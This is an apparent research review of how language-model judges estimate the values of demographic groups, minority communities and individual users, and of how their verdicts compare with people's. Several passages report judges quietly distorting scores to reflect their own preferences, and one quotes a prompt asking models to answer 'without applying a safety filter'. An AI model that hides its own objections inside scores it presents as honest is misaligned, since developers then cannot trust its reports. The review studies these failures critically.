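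All 16 models made larger errors as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with White raters, and for older raters. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) therefore direct human labels to the groups that models estimate worst.

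A narrower group can be easier to estimate. Several models became more accurate when the target narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men, and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high school education. Amin and colleagues suggest that the training data may represent these men well. Accuracy probably depends on how much a model has learned about a group, which the number of demographic labels indicates only roughly.

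Some of the rise in error may come from the smaller number of raters in narrower groups rather than from the models. With fewer raters, the percentage treated as correct is less certain, so even a perfect model would appear to make larger errors. If only ten members rated a conversation and the group's true figure was 60%, sampling error alone would add 0.024 to the mean squared error. This can't be the only factor, because for Gen Z the error fell even though there were fewer raters.

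### Telling two groups apart

An estimate can be accurate without reflecting anything specific to the group. Suppose that 65% of women and 55% of men find a comment toxic. A model that estimates 60% for both groups is off by only 5 percentage points each time, a squared error of 0.0025, even though its estimates don't distinguish women from men.

Amin and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the 120 comments. For each comment, they subtracted one group's true percentage from the other's and did the same with the estimates. They then calculated the correlation between the true and estimated differences. A model that gives every group the same estimate gets no credit on this test.

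The best models estimated how women and men would judge about as well as people did. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort reached a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.27 for people estimating the judgments of their own gender and 0.35 for people estimating those of the other. None of the differences between people and models was statistically significant.

People did better than most of the 19 models on the contrast between men and non-binary people. People who estimated for their own group reached a correlation of 0.31 and got the direction of the difference right for 68% of comments. DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B with reasoning and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort all had correlations below 0.08, significantly lower than people's. Only GPT-5.1 with low to medium effort came close to people. So a model can beat people at estimating each group's percentage and still be worse at identifying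 where two groups differ.

Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues conclude that these groups largely agree, because the true differences had a spread of only 0.032. With about 15 non-binary raters per comment, chance alone should produce a larger standard deviation than that. The figure may instead be a variance, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 18 points. In that case, the groups may differ more than the paper suggests, but much of the measured difference could be unpredictable noise. The same noise limits how high any correlation could be in the comparison with men.

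Wang and colleagues found that models have similar trouble with such differences. They had models predict whether a person's demographic background would make them more or less likely than the public to find a text offensive. In one case that a model got right, a Japanese rater was offended by a text that touched on a historically sensitive subject for Japan, although most raters were not. Japanese raters otherwise found texts offensive less often than average, so the model couldn't have relied on their general tendency. Overall, though, the models predicted the direction of such text-specific differences less than 4 points better than chance.

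### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

Amin and colleagues tested whether four models estimated non-binary people's judgments better when they used their built-in reasoning before answering. Reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy, and it sometimes made the estimates much worse. Increasing the amount of reasoning could also reduce accuracy. When GPT-5.1 went from medium to high effort, its correlation on the differences between women and men fell from 0.34 to 0.20.

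After reading the models' written reasoning, Amin and colleagues attributed this to what they call criterion drift. The model starts by estimating how many people in the group would call a comment toxic, but ends up judging whether the comment is toxic by some definition. The answers can be very different, because a comment may clearly meet a definition of toxicity even though only 70% of the group would call it toxic.

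Their main example is a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% of the raters had. This doesn't quite fit the team's explanation. The prompt's definition of toxic language covers hateful remarks about a gender, so a model applying it should have given a high estimate. Qwen seems to have used a rule that wasn't in the prompt, that people only object to insults aimed at them. Under either explanation, the model was no longer predicting what people would say.

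Whether the downward drift made a model's estimates worse depended on what it estimated without reasoning. On average, non-binary raters called the comments toxic 63% of the time. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B estimated 79%, so its estimates improved when reasoning lowered them. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano were already slightly too low, at 61% and 59%, and the same shift made their estimates worse. A better score with reasoning therefore doesn't show that a model understands the group any better.

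Amin and colleagues describe their reading of the reasoning as preliminary, but Ni and colleagues had seen something similar in 2025. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary models built on the same base. Both kinds of model predicted how annotators would split over hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot responses. The team read 40 cases in which the two kinds disagreed. In 85% of these cases, the reasoning model's answer relied on everyone applying the annotation guideline in the same way, while the ordinary model's answer took people's different backgrounds into account.

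On items that divided the annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the real split in only 18% of comparisons. Results were mixed on randomly chosen items. Ordinary models usually did better when prompted to reason in writing first. On divided items about chatbot responses, their average error was 27 points without written reasoning and 20 points with it, compared with 24 points for the reasoning models.

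These errors are all large for such a test. The minority made up at least a third of the annotators on every divided item, so a model that always answered 50% would never be more than 17 points off, and its average error would have been smaller than all three of these. A model may therefore score well on these items only because its estimates stay near 50%. The reasoning models may be as good as the ordinary ones at predicting what people think, but more prone to give estimates far from 50%.

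### Why reasoning can still help with stated values

Written reasoning can help when a judge is given one person's values, as Ghate and colleagues found with GPT-4.1-Mini. The most likely reason for the difference is that a value profile contains the standard the judge should apply. If the woman's profile says that duty to parents comes before personal ambition, the judge should check both answers against that rule, and step-by-step reasoning is well suited to this. The prompt for a group estimate contains no such rule, and a model that applies one anyway is not estimating how the group would judge.

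The form of the answer may also matter, because a judge that compares two responses only has to pick the better one, while a group estimate requires a percentage. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models reasoning that other models had written. That reasoning almost entirely determined which answer the models ranked highest, accounting for about 99% of the variation in accuracy. But how closely a model's probabilities matched the spread of human answers depended mainly on the model itself. Reasoning may therefore help more with choosing an answer than with estimating a percentage. However, the task was to judge how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another, which has little to do with values. Reasoning also brought the probabilities somewhat closer to people's in nearly every case, so the study doesn't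 suggest that it makes the estimates worse.

The kind of reasoning is a third possible explanation for the difference. Ghate and colleagues told ordinary models to reason in writing, whereas Amin and colleagues switched on the models' built-in reasoning. Ni and colleagues found that the two kinds of reasoning can have opposite effects on the same task. None of these studies tried both tasks with the same models and the same kind of reasoning, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the task.

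More structured reasoning might prevent the drift. Wang and colleagues had models estimate how the general public would see a text, then whether a particular person's demographics would shift that judgement, and finally what the person would say. The table shows the mean squared error for models that received no extra training, after the researchers averaged these predictions over all raters or over one demographic group at a time.

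| What the model did | All raters | Demographic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no demographic facts | 0.191 | 0.263 |
| Saw the facts without reasoning about their effect | 0.132 | 0.230 |
| Saw the facts and reasoned about their effect | 0.128 | 0.235 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the facts. Reasoning about them helped slightly with the overall average but not with the groups, though it did no obvious harm. All three versions also reasoned about the text, so the table doesn't show how well a model would do with no reasoning. A developer who wants to use reasoning could still copy the first step, in which the model commits to a percentage for the public before it reasons about the group.

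Surprisingly, facts about individual raters improved the estimate for the whole group. Wang and colleagues found that models without these facts overestimated agreement. For 37% of the texts, these models predicted that fewer than 10% of people would object, but this was true of only 17% of the texts. When the models were given demographic facts and reasoned about their effect, the predicted share fell to 26%. Reasoning about a specific person may have led the models to account for differences between people.

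### From a group to one of its members

Even a perfect estimate of a group's views is a poor guide to one member's, since a judge that goes with the majority is wrong for everyone in the minority. In Wang and colleagues' study, demographic facts left the untrained models' accuracy on individual verdicts at about 59%, though they improved the models' estimates of group averages. Personal quirks cancel out in an average, which makes a small demographic effect easier to see. This helps explain why the group estimates here were good while the results for personas, which mostly came from attempts to predict individuals, were poor.

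The groups in these studies are also demographic, and people who share a demographic label don't necessarily share values. Wang and colleagues found that no single attribute, such as gender or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Pairs of raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and sharing a group changed that rate by at most 3.1 points. In principle, one could estimate the average for a group defined by its values, such as women who put duty to parents before ambition, but researchers would need first-person labels from many such women to check the estimate. Amin and colleagues didn't test any group of this kind.

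They tested toxicity and chatbot safety, and they warn against assuming that the results extend to moral or policy judgements, political orientation or cultural values. They are concerned that training data may cover such views unevenly and make a model's bias worse, so the model needs to be checked against people's judgements in each new domain. This warning applies to the woman's question about family and career.

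*From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) suggests that politics may be a particular problem. Three models judged whether comments were hateful, first as a liberal and then as a conservative. The majority verdicts of real liberals and conservatives agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, but the models' liberal and conservative verdicts agreed much less, with kappas between 0.21 and 0.40. One model, Mistral's Nemo 12B, greatly exaggerated the political divide, although it had come close to the human level of agreement between groups on gender, race, religion and sexuality.

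This test used only 96 comments and models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and it collected a single verdict from each persona instead of a percentage. Piot and Parapar also asked each persona to predict how the opposite group would judge a comment. This brought Llama 3.1 8B's answers closer to the other group's real verdicts in most cases but hardly changed Nemo's, so a prompt that works with one model may not work with another.

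## Minority and contrarian values

A contrarian profile opposes the judge's leanings or combines views that rarely go together. The woman who asked about family and career would have such a profile if she believed that God is very important, that children should learn obedience and that abortion should be legal. People with contrarian profiles need a personalised judge most, but evaluators far from the consensus are harder to predict, and models tend to make larger errors for rare groups.

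### Three causes of failure

A judge's training data may contain little about a group, or mostly stereotypes. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written story that presents *umxhentso*, a traditional dance of the AmaXhosa in South Africa, as a food. An AmaXhosa reader spotted the mistake, but a judge whose training data rarely included the word would have no basis for catching it.

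A judge may also grade by its own leanings even when it can describe a group's views accurately. The beliefs of devout Christians are well known, yet all six judges that Ghate and colleagues tested favoured secular answers when given no profile.

Safety training can make a judge soften or refuse a view that it understands. If the target person wants the state to ban a minority religion, the judge might decline to choose between two responses, or give both 5 out of 10 whatever they contain.

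These failures need different remedies. Information about the group, or labels from its members, can make up for missing knowledge. More information may not remove a leaning, so the developer may have to correct the scores or change the judge. If the judge understands a view but won't apply it, the developer needs a different model, or at least a record of the refusals. The table shows which results would suggest each cause.

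| What the developer does | Little or stereotyped evidence | Opposing leaning | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a written account of the group's values | Accuracy rises a lot | Errors mostly remain | Errors mostly remain |
| Compares mild and extreme views on the same side | Errors depend on how familiar each view is | Errors on both | Errors mainly on extreme views |
| Reads the wrong verdicts | Errors differ in direction from group to group | Errors favour the judge's no-profile choices | Refusals, caveats and middling scores |

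A judge that lacks information may fall back on its own leanings, so errors that favor those leanings are weak evidence of bias until the developer has supplied the missing information.

Masking names is another useful check. *Poli-Bias* (2026) has a judge compare answers about international conflicts, and hides the countries' names to test whether the judge favours some of them. A developer could likewise remove the name of a religion or party from a profile but keep the stated values. If accuracy rises, the judge was probably relying on a stereotype attached to the name.

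### Tests with non-Western communities

Ochieng and colleagues compared judges with members of five African communities. Nineteen members scored 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes for how well they fitted the member's own community, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, used the same scale. The table shows how closely the judges' scores tracked the members' average, and how well the members agreed with each other (1 is perfect agreement).

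| Community | Judges' correlation with members | Agreement among members |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.63 |

The AmaXhosa result is the most telling. Their representatives agreed with each other about as well as the Luo did, so disagreement among them can't explain why the judges tracked one community closely and the other hardly at all. (With about 40 stories per community, none of the AmaXhosa correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests.)

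The correlation means less for Xichangana because members gave nearly every story a similarly low score, averaging 24.5. The judges scored the same stories 35 to 45 points higher. Members complained, among other things, that the stories' Portuguese sounded Brazilian, which a judge could easily miss if it only checks for fluency. But two judges scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. Because the errors go in both directions, they look more like missing knowledge than a general tendency to score too high or too low.

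*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found a similar failure with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older judge. The judge agreed closely with a human annotator on one of four criteria (a weighted kappa of 0.83), but kappa was only about 0.1 on two others. The annotator's average score on each of those two was 0.054, so if scores were whole numbers, at most 5.4% of responses received anything above zero, and a judge that always answered zero would have matched the annotator about 95% of the time. Gemini matched the annotator 60% of the time because it scored responses much more leniently.

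Judges do much better when they have a written standard. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges checked whether responses followed a documented cultural norm. Each matched the majority of three annotators on 18 of 20 responses, and when a judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that judges are generous towards unfamiliar cultures partly because they lack a standard to check against.

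A judge's agreement with people on overall quality doesn't show that it can score how well a response fits a particular group's values. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) tested a judge on responses written for subgroups in Singapore. On which response was better overall, the judge agreed with three annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.57 and 0.55), but it was less reliable on cultural authenticity. The annotators were Singaporeans or long-term residents in general, rather than members of each subgroup, so most of them were probably judging how well responses fit other people's values.

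### Conservative and religious values

In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) checked three judges chosen from across the political range they had seen in early tests: Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges scored three control texts on a scale from −100 (entirely right-wing) to 100 (entirely left-wing). The left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5, which is somewhat to the left.

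This calibration tests whether a judge can locate a stance, but not whether it can grade how well an answer fits a user's values. A judge could correctly place an answer at −60 and still mark it down for a conservative user because it rates the answer as unkind or badly argued. The calibration would not reveal this, since the judges were given no target person.

The 15.5 is also weaker evidence of a leaning than it seems. It comes from a single text, which may not have been perfectly balanced. The judges scored ten traits, five liberal and five conservative, and a formula combined those scores into a position on the scale. "Nuanced pragmatism" appears to be one of the liberal traits, so a text could score as left-leaning just for weighing both sides.

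A judge's ability to locate a response's stance may still be useful for grading fit. A developer could have the judge only place the response on a political scale, then calculate fit from the distance between that placement and the person's own position. The judge's preferences would then be able to affect the result less, although placing responses 15 points too far left would make balanced answers look too left-wing for a centrist.

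*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score each possible answer to survey questions, then converted the scores into distributions of opinion. The models, mostly from 2023, came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme politics less well. The order of the groups by closeness was fairly similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67), and describing the target group in the prompt didn't remove the bias. Some of the gap may be arithmetic, since a spread-out distribution is closer to a group whose members disagree than to one whose members nearly all give the same answer. In EVALUESTEER, results were only slightly worse for traditional users than for secular ones, but the user groups were too mixed for this to be conclusive.

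*FaithfulBench* (2026) comes closer to grading by religious values. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 score whether advice upholds the faith that a user professes, across eight traditions. For each scenario, the judges receive guidance that includes relevant religious texts, so they don't have to rely on what they learned about the tradition in training. This is a sensible remedy for missing knowledge, but it measures advice against the tradition rather than the believer's own values. The judges would score advice to the Catholic woman who supports abortion rights by how well it fits her church's teachings.

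*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) uses a judge only to detect whether an answer to an everyday ethical question mentions religion. This can reveal that models leave religion out of their answers, but not whether a judge would grade such an answer fairly for a believer.

### When a leaning is really leniency

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested six judges that read both images and text, three from US developers and three from Chinese developers. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings on five-point scales. For example, Americans might see a convenience store meal as low quality, while people in China might see it as a fresh and reliable dinner. Annotators in each group largely agreed with each other, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12.

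The judges' scores were closer to the Chinese ratings, with an average error of 1.03 points, than to the American ones, with an average error of 1.37. This was mainly because the judges rarely gave low scores. On the 213 images that Americans rated 2 or lower, the judges scored that low only 10% to 24% of the time. The Chinese annotators gave higher ratings than the Americans on most of the disputed images, so a judge that tended to score high appeared to match Chinese taste.

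A persona that matched the image's culture reduced the average error from 1.09 to 0.81. But even the persona that most strongly favoured American standards led the judges to rate only 22% to 27% of the images that Americans disliked 1 or 2. The personas partly corrected the judges' generosity, but some leaning remained, and showing the judges five examples of a group's own ratings increased it. Generous scoring is a particular problem for people with strict values, because their profile often calls for a low score. If the judge won't give low scores, its ratings will favour more permissive people.

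The way developers choose a judge can further disadvantage minority views. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai law essay that one examiner scored 1 and two others scored 7 and 8. The three main automated judges gave it 5.5 to 6, and more capable models were no closer to the strict examiner's reading. A developer who picked the judge that best matched the panel's average would have rejected any judge that agreed with the strict examiner. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) chose its judge, GPT-5.4, from six models by how closely each agreed with the others. That method consults no believers and could favour whatever leaning the models share.

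### Unlikely combinations of views

The evidence on people with unusual combinations of views comes from models that write text or answer questionnaires, not from judges that grade responses. It is still relevant because a judge has to combine the same information.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports an early test of models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old. The team paired a group label with an opinion, such as a liberal who supports more military spending, and asked the models for statements this person would agree with, and GPT-4 then labelled which side each statement supported. Such mixed views are common. In the team's analysis of a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

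On political topics, 92.5% of statements supported the opinion stated in the prompt when that opinion was typical of the group the prompt named, and 75.9% did when it was unusual. The gap averaged 9.7 points across politics, race and gender. When the prompt gave the opinion without a group label, the figure for politics was 91.6%. Adding a label that matched the opinion therefore raised support by less than one point, while adding one that clashed with it lowered support by nearly 16. If judges behave the same way, a developer who has a person's stated values may do better to leave the label out.

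Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found more recent signs that political labels matter on their own. They asked 13 models to comment on news events and told them the user's political group, the user's opinion, or both. Some models shifted their stance more in response to the group and others in response to the opinion, and how strongly a model reacted to one didn't predict how strongly it reacted to the other. A developer would therefore have to test each judge's reactions to both.

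In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer description would overcome the stereotype. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models either a short political label or several sentences about the persona's principles, then had them answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis. The longer descriptions moved the larger models further towards the intended position, mainly on economic questions, but did not help models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

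The models still failed with one persona, the authoritarian left-winger. Their answers moved in the intended direction on 74% of economic statements but only 48% of social ones, where chance is 50%. These figures exclude the smallest model, which answered at chance.

The causes of failure are hard to separate in this case. Safety training could be making the models avoid authoritarian answers, but they refused in only 0.04% of their written explanations on these social statements. When given an authoritarian right-wing persona, the same seven models moved in the authoritarian direction on about 67% of social statements. A general unwillingness to express authoritarian views should have affected both personas. Perhaps the models stereotype authoritarian views as right-wing.

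The test may also be at fault. Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The test counts that as a libertarian answer, but many authoritarian socialists would agree with it. Debevc and colleagues conclude that their experiment can't separate the effects of training data, safety training and test design.

They also tried a prompt that told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". Without a persona, this raised agreement with the racial superiority statement by 1.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3. It also raised agreement with a statement about astrology, which raises few safety concerns, by 1.20 points. The prompt seems to have made the models more agreeable in general, so the first increase isn't proof that safety training had been holding them back. A developer who uses a prompt like this to test for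 softening should include harmless statements for comparison.

A persona that changes a model's stated opinions may not change how the model judges. Debevc and colleagues found that political personas could move models' questionnaire answers across most of the scale but only modestly affected how the same models classified hate speech.

### Flattening

Models can also misrepresent a group by portraying its members as too alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call this flattening in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. A judge that flattens groups would give a response the same score for every conservative, or for every Muslim.

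Liu and colleagues saw signs of a trade-off between following instructions and preserving variety. GPT-3.5 expressed the requested opinion most reliably, but its statements were also by far the most alike. The average difference in meaning between two statements was 0.186 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.353 and 0.535 for the other models. A developer who only checks whether a model gets a group's typical view right would therefore prefer the model that shows the least variety within the group. A better check would include several members of the same group who disagree with each other.

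### Directing human labels to the groups a model predicts worst

If a model predicts some groups badly, a developer can spend a limited budget of human labels on them. Mehrotra and colleagues developed a way to do this without knowing in advance which groups those are. The model first labels every text. The researchers then collect half of the human labels at random and train a second, much simpler model to predict the squared error from the annotator's demographics. They draw the remaining labels in three batches and update the error predictor after each. The probability of collecting a label from annotator *i*, who has demographics $d_i$, is

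$$\pi_i \propto \widehat{\text{err}}(d_i),$$

with some random sampling mixed in so that no group drops out entirely.

Because this oversamples some people, each label gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection. A label with a 20% chance therefore counts five times. In simplified form, the estimate for a group is the model's average plus the weighted average difference between people's labels and the model's. If the model's average offensiveness rating for a group is 2.4 and people's ratings in the sample are 0.5 lower on average after weighting, the corrected estimate is 1.9.

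The team tested this on politeness and offensiveness ratings with a budget of 200 labels out of 1,000. GPT-5.2's predictions were worst for people aged 50 and over. The table shows the average error in percentage points over 20 trials.

| Method | Politeness, all ages | Politeness, 50 and over | Offensiveness, all ages | Offensiveness, 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, no human labels | 7.0 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
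| Labels collected at random | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Labels directed to the worst groups | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Compared with random collection, targeting reduced the error for older people by 2.4 points on politeness and 0.4 on offensiveness, but it increased the average error across age groups. On offensiveness, nearly all of the improvement over the persona prompt came from having any human labels at all. The gains are modest partly because targeting gave older people only a few more labels, about 12 instead of 9 on politeness and 26 instead of 22 on offensiveness.

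Targeting labels can help only if the model's error varies between groups. It didn't on datasets about irony and hate speech, so the team expected no benefit and didn't run the method. The error predictor also can't distinguish a group that the model misunderstands from one whose members disagree with each other, so it directs labels to both.

Mehrotra and colleagues grouped people by demographics but suggest that grouping them by ideology would also work. Ideological groups would suit contrarian values better, provided the developer can find out people's values before deciding whom to ask. The result would still be a group average, so it could correct a judge's estimate for tradition-minded women as a group but not its verdict for an individual woman among them.

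### Should a judge grade by harmful values?

Suppose a profile describes someone who believes that one race is superior to the others. One response agrees with this person, and another politely objects. The first response fits the person's values better, but it isn't obvious that the judge should report this.

The argument for an honest score is that a judge can measure how well a response fits a set of values without endorsing them. Someone who studies whether chatbots pander to extremists needs to know which responses extremists would like. If the judge marks those responses down because they conflict with its own values, the study will underestimate how much a chatbot panders.

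Somebody also has to decide which values are harmful. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's rubric for political bias, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that political traditions understand differently. If secular-leaning judges make the decision, they might start to bias their scores for a woman who wants children to learn obedience.

The argument for limits is strongest when the scores train a model. A model rewarded for text that appeals to a racist will learn to write racist text. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's cultural leaning can pass into the next model through training, and a harmful profile that the judge follows faithfully could do the same. *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?* (2023) gave early evidence that personas affect safety, finding that four dialogue systems became more or less likely to produce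 or agree with harmful statements depending on the persona they adopted. Scoring can also enable harm without training, since anyone with access to an accurate judge could generate a hundred pieces of propaganda and keep the one that scores highest.

Developers can address most of these concerns without distorting the score. They can leave harmful profiles out of training, or require a response to pass a separate safety check before rewarding its fit. Other people can then see and dispute the limit, which they can't do when the judge adjusts its scores without disclosing it. This doesn't solve the propaganda problem, where the judge may have to refuse.

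An open refusal is still much better than a distorted score. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses and objects to the values involved in 20 of them. If it declines those 20 and gets 72 of the other 80 right, the developer can report 90% accuracy on 80% of the cases. If it instead picks the response it finds less harmful in those 20, and that response is always the worse fit, its accuracy drops to 72%, and nobody can tell whether it misunderstood the values or objected to them.

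The judge could therefore report separately how well a response fits the values, how harmful it is, and whether the judge refused to judge it. The judge in *Poli-Bias* already labels each response it reads as no refusal, a partial refusal or a full one, separately from its bias scores. A judge could label its own verdicts in the same way. But the developer can't rely on those labels alone, because models in earlier tests often presented as random choices that reflected their own preferences. One way to check is to include some pairs of responses in which the better fit is obvious but objectionable, and count how often the judge picks the wrong response without declaring a refusal.

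## Checking the judge against people

Before relying on a judge, developers usually compare some of its verdicts with people's. For judges that grade how well a response suits a particular user, published results range from agreement above 90% to a weak correlation. The studies differ mainly in what they asked people to do. The judges' ability doesn't explain the range, since the highest figure belongs to Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, and some of the lowest belong to the far more capable GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

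### Agreement above 90%

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Qwen2.5 32B and human annotators favoured the same response in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Each pair answers a question about the arts, lifestyle or society, and comes with about five rubrics, which are points the person who asked wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubrics and the other to avoid them. For example, one question about a problem at work has the rubric "Communication with Supervisor", so one response encourages the user to talk to the supervisor and the other gives only technical advice.

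Annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for how well it met the rubrics. Responses written to meet the rubrics averaged about 4.9, and the others about 1.5. In 156 pairs, annotators found a response unsatisfactory and the team had it rewritten to address their criticism. The final pairs were so clear-cut that annotators favoured the intended response in 2,827 of them.

These labels measure whether a response covers a list of points drawn from needs the users had stated. The users never rated the responses, so the labels don't show which ones they would have preferred.

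Even on this easy task, the judge's scores were less accurate than its choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the fitting responses an average of 0.97 and the others 0.12. The judge's averages were 0.86 and 0.39. This difference matters little for picking the better of two responses, but a developer who trained a model on the scores would substantially reward responses that people thought hardly fit at all.

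The benchmark is mainly meant to test reward models, which did much worse. The team tested 22 of them, including general-purpose models acting as judges, without the rubrics or any information about the user. Accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 75.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest. Given the rubrics, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

A judge that knows nothing about a user can hardly be expected to infer that user's wishes, though the team treats this gap as a failure to personalise. Scores well above 50% don't show personalisation, because some rubrics list things that most people want from advice. The fitting responses were also somewhat better in general. On questions about society, annotators rated them 4.97 for helpfulness and the others 4.30.

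A fairer test gave the reward models the user's earlier questions, which generally lowered their accuracy. When a separately trained model first turned those questions into likely rubrics, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. So judges seem able to apply a person's criteria when given them in writing, but have trouble inferring them from the person's earlier questions.

The second high figure comes from *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026). Its questions came from URS Bench, a collection of real requests for advice, creative ideas and entertainment. Nine computer science graduate students saw a question, a user profile and two responses, and chose the more personalised and useful response. The judge, GPT-OSS 120B, matched the students' majority choice 90.14% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of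 0.80.

Li and colleagues had a language model write the profiles from the posts of users of Bluesky, a social network, and then combined them with the URS questions, which other people had asked. The "user" in each comparison therefore had one person's question and another person's interests, so no real user could say whether the students were right.

The responses came from two small models, before and after the team trained them to personalise. For one model, training raised the judge's average score from 5.59 to 7.27 out of 10, so in many pairs one response was probably just better. The sample may also be smaller than the 419 judgements the students made, because no whole number of matches out of 419 gives 90.14%. That figure would fit 128 matches in 142 pairs, with about three students judging each pair.

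### When the conversations come from real users

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found much lower agreement. They started from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and split personalisation into three steps. A model extracts facts about the user from old conversations, selects the ones relevant to a new question, and uses them in its answer. Three crowdworkers checked the results of each step.

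The crowdworkers questioned or rejected many of the facts about users that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted in the first step. The share was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for the synthetic ones that most benchmarks use. In 54% of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for instance by concluding from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16%, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user, as when it credited someone who asked for a fictional cover letter with five years of marketing experience. A judge that relies on such a profile may apply it faithfully and still score responses against values the user doesn't hold.

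For the second step, crowdworkers and five models decided whether each of nearly 4,000 facts should affect the answer to a particular question. People marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, and the models marked 40% to 60%. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.597 between two models, 0.426 between two people and 0.300 between a model and a person. Two judges that agree with each other may therefore share a mistake. Li and colleagues checked their judge partly by comparing its scores with those of a second model. That comparison can't detect an error that both models make.

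People and judges mark facts at different rates, which explains much of the low kappa. Suppose that people mark 20% of facts and a judge marks 50%, including every fact that people marked. They agree in 70% of cases and would agree in 50% by chance, so kappa is only 0.4, even though the judge missed nothing. The models came close to this pattern. They found 82% to 98% of the facts that most of the crowdworkers considered relevant, but only 27% to 37% of the facts they marked were among those facts.

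The models may also have followed the instructions more literally than people did. The instructions were to answer yes if a fact would change the response in any way, including its tone or examples. One question was about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and one fact in the user's profile was that they were creative. An untrained model, Qwen3 4B, marked this fact relevant because an answer could mention how composers use modes. That is a defensible reading of "any way", but most people would just want the definition.

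(The caption to a screenshot of this task says that annotators saw the models' votes. If that was true throughout the study, people's answers may have moved towards the models', and the real gap could be wider.)

In the third step, the five models wrote one generic answer and one personalised answer to each question, using only facts that most of the crowdworkers had found relevant. The crowdworkers rated which answer they preferred in light of each fact, on a scale from 1 (generic) to 5 (personalised). They rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, and their average rating was 3.18. The same models then acted as judges.

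| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Every judge overestimated the benefit of personalisation. Llama did so by the most but also had the highest correlation, since a judge can rank answers fairly well while scoring all of them too high. (The paper's text credits the proprietary models with the best correlations, which doesn't match its own figures.)

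A correlation of about 0.37 sounds poor, but people didn't agree much either. The correlation between two crowdworkers was 0.325. If any two raters correlate at *r*, another rater of the same kind should correlate with the average of *k* raters at

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}},$$

which gives about 0.44 for three raters. The best judges were therefore not far behind an extra crowdworker. This makes them look better as substitutes for crowdworkers, but it also means that the standard itself was shaky.

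### Answers that only mention the user

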